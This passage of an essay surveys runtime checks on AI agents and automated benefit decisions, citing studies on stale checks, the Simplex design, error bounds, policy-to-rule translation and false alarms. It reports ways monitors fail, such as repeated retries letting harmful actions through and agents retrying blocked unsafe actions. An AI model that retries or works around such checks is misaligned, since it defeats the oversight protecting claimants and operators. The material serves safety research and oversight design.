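| The employer cut her hours in March, but both offices still have her February pay | The figures agree and the order goes out |
| The record gives 15,200, she earns 14,400 and the income limit is 15,000 | The difference is under 10% and the order goes out |
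| She is newly self-employed and the tax office has no figure yet | There is nothing to compare |
| A rule demands repayment because she returned a form late from hospital | Her income is correct and the order goes out |

A better version would calculate the decision with each figure and hold the order if the results differ. This would catch the third case and ignore differences that don't affect the decision. For the fourth, the agency has to choose what happens when data is missing. If the order goes through, newly self-employed people get no protection, but if it is held, a fault at the tax office could halt every case. Reddy and colleagues' checks let an action through whenever the check crashed.

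HMRC, the British tax authority, had similar problems when it looked for families who had left the country but still claimed Child Benefit. It used Home Office travel data to open 23,794 enquiries, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). The data record an intention to travel, so a parent who cancelled a trip could appear to have left. The National Audit Office explains that HMRC's 2024 pilot therefore began by searching payroll tax records for signs that the parent was still working in the UK.

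HMRC left out this early check when it expanded the programme in August 2025. In a written answer published by UK Parliament (2025), the government said this was meant to streamline the process and affected about 23,500 enquiries. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* reports that suspensions of payments to eligible families became much more common as a result. HMRC later restored the check, but The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* points out that payroll records don't cover parents who are self-employed or living on benefits. Families who had flown home through Dublin could still appear never to have returned.

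### Changes between the check and the action

Like an approval, a check can go out of date before the action runs. Suppose a team may spend 10 credits and has spent 9, and two agents each ask to spend one more. Each check finds that 9 credits have been spent and approves the request, so the team spends 11. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) describes this problem. The usual solution is for the database to test the condition and make the change in a single step.

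Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared several checks on 16 computer operations, such as deleting files and granting access. When they forced another change between a separate check and the action, 45.5% of attempts had unsafe effects, with or without the check. But when changes arrived at random times, the separate check let through at most 0.2%.

Two of the single-step checks prevented every unsafe effect that the written conditions covered. A version check blocks an action if the record has changed since the agent read it, while a condition check tests only the facts that make the action safe. After harmless changes, the version check blocked 80% of actions and the condition check blocked none. Zheng and colleagues then tested five hazards that their conditions had left out, such as an expired approval. The condition check missed all five, while the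 version check stopped three because it reacts to any change in the record, including those nobody foresaw as dangerous. A more precise rule therefore causes fewer false alarms but depends more on its author anticipating every hazard.

### The Simplex design

A check can hand control to another program instead of only blocking an action. This is called the Simplex design, and *GURU* (2026) traces it to work by Sha in 2001. A complex controller that nobody can fully verify does the normal work, and a decision module switches to a simpler, verified controller when the system approaches the limits of safe operation. Engineers have used the design in aircraft and spacecraft. According to *ADMITBench* (2026), a later version works even when the complex controller's internals are unavailable, as they usually are to a company that rents access to an AI model.

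A delivery drone steered by a neural network might also have a simple controller that can only slow down and land. The decision module has to switch to it while the drone still has enough height and battery power to land, so the module needs accurate measurements of both. If the altimeter gives a false reading, the module may switch too late.

The design is harder to apply to AI agents that do office work. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls this an open question, because such agents fail through faulty reasoning or by not following procedures. No measurement equivalent to altitude shows how close an agent is to sending a harmful email. A benefits agency can fall back on paying the last verified amounts, but it still needs a reliable signal for when to switch.

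Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a limit on such checks. Take two situations that require different decisions. Let *α* be the risk that the check allows a harmful action, *β* the chance that it fails to allow a good one, and *δ* how far the available evidence differs between the two situations, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Then

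***α* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1**

Suppose two claimants' records both give pay of 1,200 a week, but one claimant is really paid that amount a month. If the software has only the records, *δ* is 0. If it lets through 90% of justified repayment orders, *β* is 0.1, so *α* must be at least 0.9. More computing power doesn't help, because the software can't distinguish the two people. Evidence from a separate source, such as payslips, can raise *δ*.

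Wan and colleagues also show how retries can weaken a check that sometimes errs by chance. If the check wrongly passes 5% of harmful actions, and its mistakes are independent, the probability that at least one of ten harmful proposals gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. With 50 proposals it is 92%. Zheng and colleagues found that small language models retried the unsafe action after 48.2% of blocks when told only that a record's version had changed, but after only 1.6% when the message named the failed condition and its current value.

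### A layer between AI recommendations and enforcement

In network security, an AI system may recommend that a firewall block or quarantine a device. *State-Machine Governance of Adaptive Enforcement* (Agbedo and Qu, 2026) evaluates a software layer that checks such a recommendation before it takes effect. The layer checks who requested the change, what evidence supports it and whether the rules permit it. After the change, it checks whether all the firewalls have reached the intended state. If they have not, it tries to restore the earlier state within 60 seconds.

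Agbedo and Qu ran 36 scenarios twice, once with this layer and once with a scripted imitation of human operators. Both runs of a scenario had the same starting state, network data and AI recommendation. They scored each run from 0 to 1 by averaging four components: whether the records made the change traceable, whether they identified who was responsible and the supporting evidence, whether they were complete, and whether any required rollback worked in time. The average was 0.972 with the layer and 0.720 without it. The layer scored higher in 26 pairs, the same in nine and lower in one.

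Three of the score's four components measure records, so the score is weak evidence of whether the changes were right. The researchers derived the AI's confidence from the correct labels in the data, giving attacks high values and harmless traffic low ones. The study therefore doesn't show how the layer would handle a confident but mistaken recommendation. The firewalls were also simulated, and the scoring rules differed somewhat between the two conditions, as Agbedo and Qu acknowledge.

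The layer scored lowest in a case where it correctly refused an unauthenticated request but kept no record of the refusal. In another scenario, a slow firewall connection delayed the rollback to about 121 seconds, twice the limit. The layer could detect this failure but could not make the firewall respond faster.

### Requirements that nobody wrote down

StateM, a program that guides AI agents through long tasks, divides the work into phases such as planning, implementation and handoff. An agent must pass each phase's checks before entering the next. In *StateM*, Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026) distinguish these checks by the evidence they provide. A command run by the host computer can give independent evidence, whereas a checklist ticked off by the agent gives only the agent's own report. A review by another language model adds a separate judgment but not a firm test.

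With StateM, GPT-5.5 completed 92.1% of a set of command-line tasks, compared with a published result of 83.1% without it. Qin and colleagues developed the procedures on those same tasks, so part of the gain may come from tailoring the procedures to them. In a separate set of business tasks, success rose from 86.1% to 91.7% on the examples used to develop the procedures, but only from 84.7% to 85.2% on new ones. They describe StateM as providing "control points, not a correctness oracle". It can stop an agent from skipping a requirement in its procedure, but it can't detect a requirement that neither the procedure nor the agent has introduced. It also can't generally reverse effects outside its own records.

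The personal assistant that Wu studied had 827 automatic checks, which ran daily and when the code changed, not before each action. In 12 of the 15 incidents they failed to prevent, the problem was of a kind that no check tested for, so even perfect versions of the existing checks could have caught at most three.

For months, 67 of the checks ran empty instructions and reported success because the software looked for their code in the wrong field. Wu discovered this after breaking a rule to test a new check, which didn't react. In another case, diagnostic tools had no permission to inspect a disk and returned nothing, which the system recorded as normal. A check should therefore report "could not look" separately from "found nothing wrong", and its operators should regularly introduce a violation to test whether the check detects it.

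### Turning a policy into rules

Someone still has to translate a written requirement into a test. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model turn an airline's and a retailer's policies into rules for an agent. Counting structural defects alone, 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the retail rules were defective. For example, the model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the tools needed for logging in. Another rule would have required a customer's approval just to look up a flight's status.

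A program without AI repaired or removed these rules. The remaining ones reduced violations from 66.3% to 2.6% of the agent's changes for the airline, and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. Careful translation can thus make checks very effective, but the program could only find rules that couldn't work as written, so this kind of test will pass a working rule even if the policy behind it is wrong.

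### False alarms

Rules that block too much give people a reason to switch them off. Reddy and colleagues compared each block with the correct solution to the task. Their cancellation check was right all 161 times it blocked a change, but their baggage check was right only 2 of the 42 times. In a banking test by Yu and colleagues, one rule allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or paid before. It blocked every payment to an attacker's account, but it also blocked payment of a genuine bill whose account number appeared only on the bill. The share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 79.2% to 70.8%.

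False alarms can outnumber real ones even when a check is fairly accurate, because most actions are harmless. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested a program that checks computer commands before they run. It caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10% of valid ones. If 100 of an agent's 100,000 commands were invalid, the program would catch about 96 of them and raise 9,990 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real.

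Althoubi suggests blocking a command only when a test is certain to be right, such as when the command calls a program that doesn't exist, and issuing a warning in doubtful cases. The certain tests caught half the invalid commands without any false alarms. But catching the other half would depend on the warnings, which users may learn to ignore.

### Truth, fairness and intent

A state check can establish that two records agree but not that they are true, because both may come from the same faulty source.

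Fairness is difficult to test because people must first agree on what it requires. The "fair" AI in the European Commission's hiring and lending experiment would have complied with a rule against using gender or nationality, yet the professionals it advised still showed nationality bias. A rule could compare acceptance rates instead, but someone would have to decide which differences are unfair and which reflect relevant qualifications.

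The data often doesn't show intent. In Michigan, for example, many claimants had received too much money without meaning to commit fraud. Althoubi's program also can't check whether a valid command does what the user wanted. An AI model can try to judge this, as Anthropic's classifier did when it blocked 89% of dangerous commands. However, its judgment is less predictable than a fixed rule and may also rest on missing or false information.

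### Where people are still needed

People who know the work have to write the rules, because they know how records go wrong. A programmer may check that a pay period is either "weekly" or "monthly", while an experienced caseworker might suggest comparing the yearly total with the claimant's previous income. The caseworker should also specify what happens when the comparison isn't possible.

Somebody then has to deal with the blocked cases. In one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, the agent hit the same block repeatedly and never found a permitted solution. An employee who takes over such a case needs evidence from outside the system and the authority to correct the record. If they can only release or cancel the order, the next check will block the same case again.

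Delays matter too, especially for families waiting for a benefit. HMRC now gives parents a month to respond before it suspends payments. *AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends pausing only the actions that depend on a blocked action, then rechecking them against current data once a person has decided.

People also have to question the rules, including those that never trigger an alarm. The agency could regularly compare a random sample of approved cases with claimants' payslips, which would reveal errors that its checks don't look for. The owner of Wu's assistant did a simpler review, reading the output for half an hour each week as an ordinary user would, and this kept finding more problems than the automatic checks. Complaints can help too, since a claimant may be the first to notice that a rule makes no sense.

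When a rule proves wrong, the authority to change it should belong to someone other than the agent it restricts. Qin and colleagues would let an agent add stricter checks as it works, but would require someone with special permission to approve weakening or removing a check the user has set.
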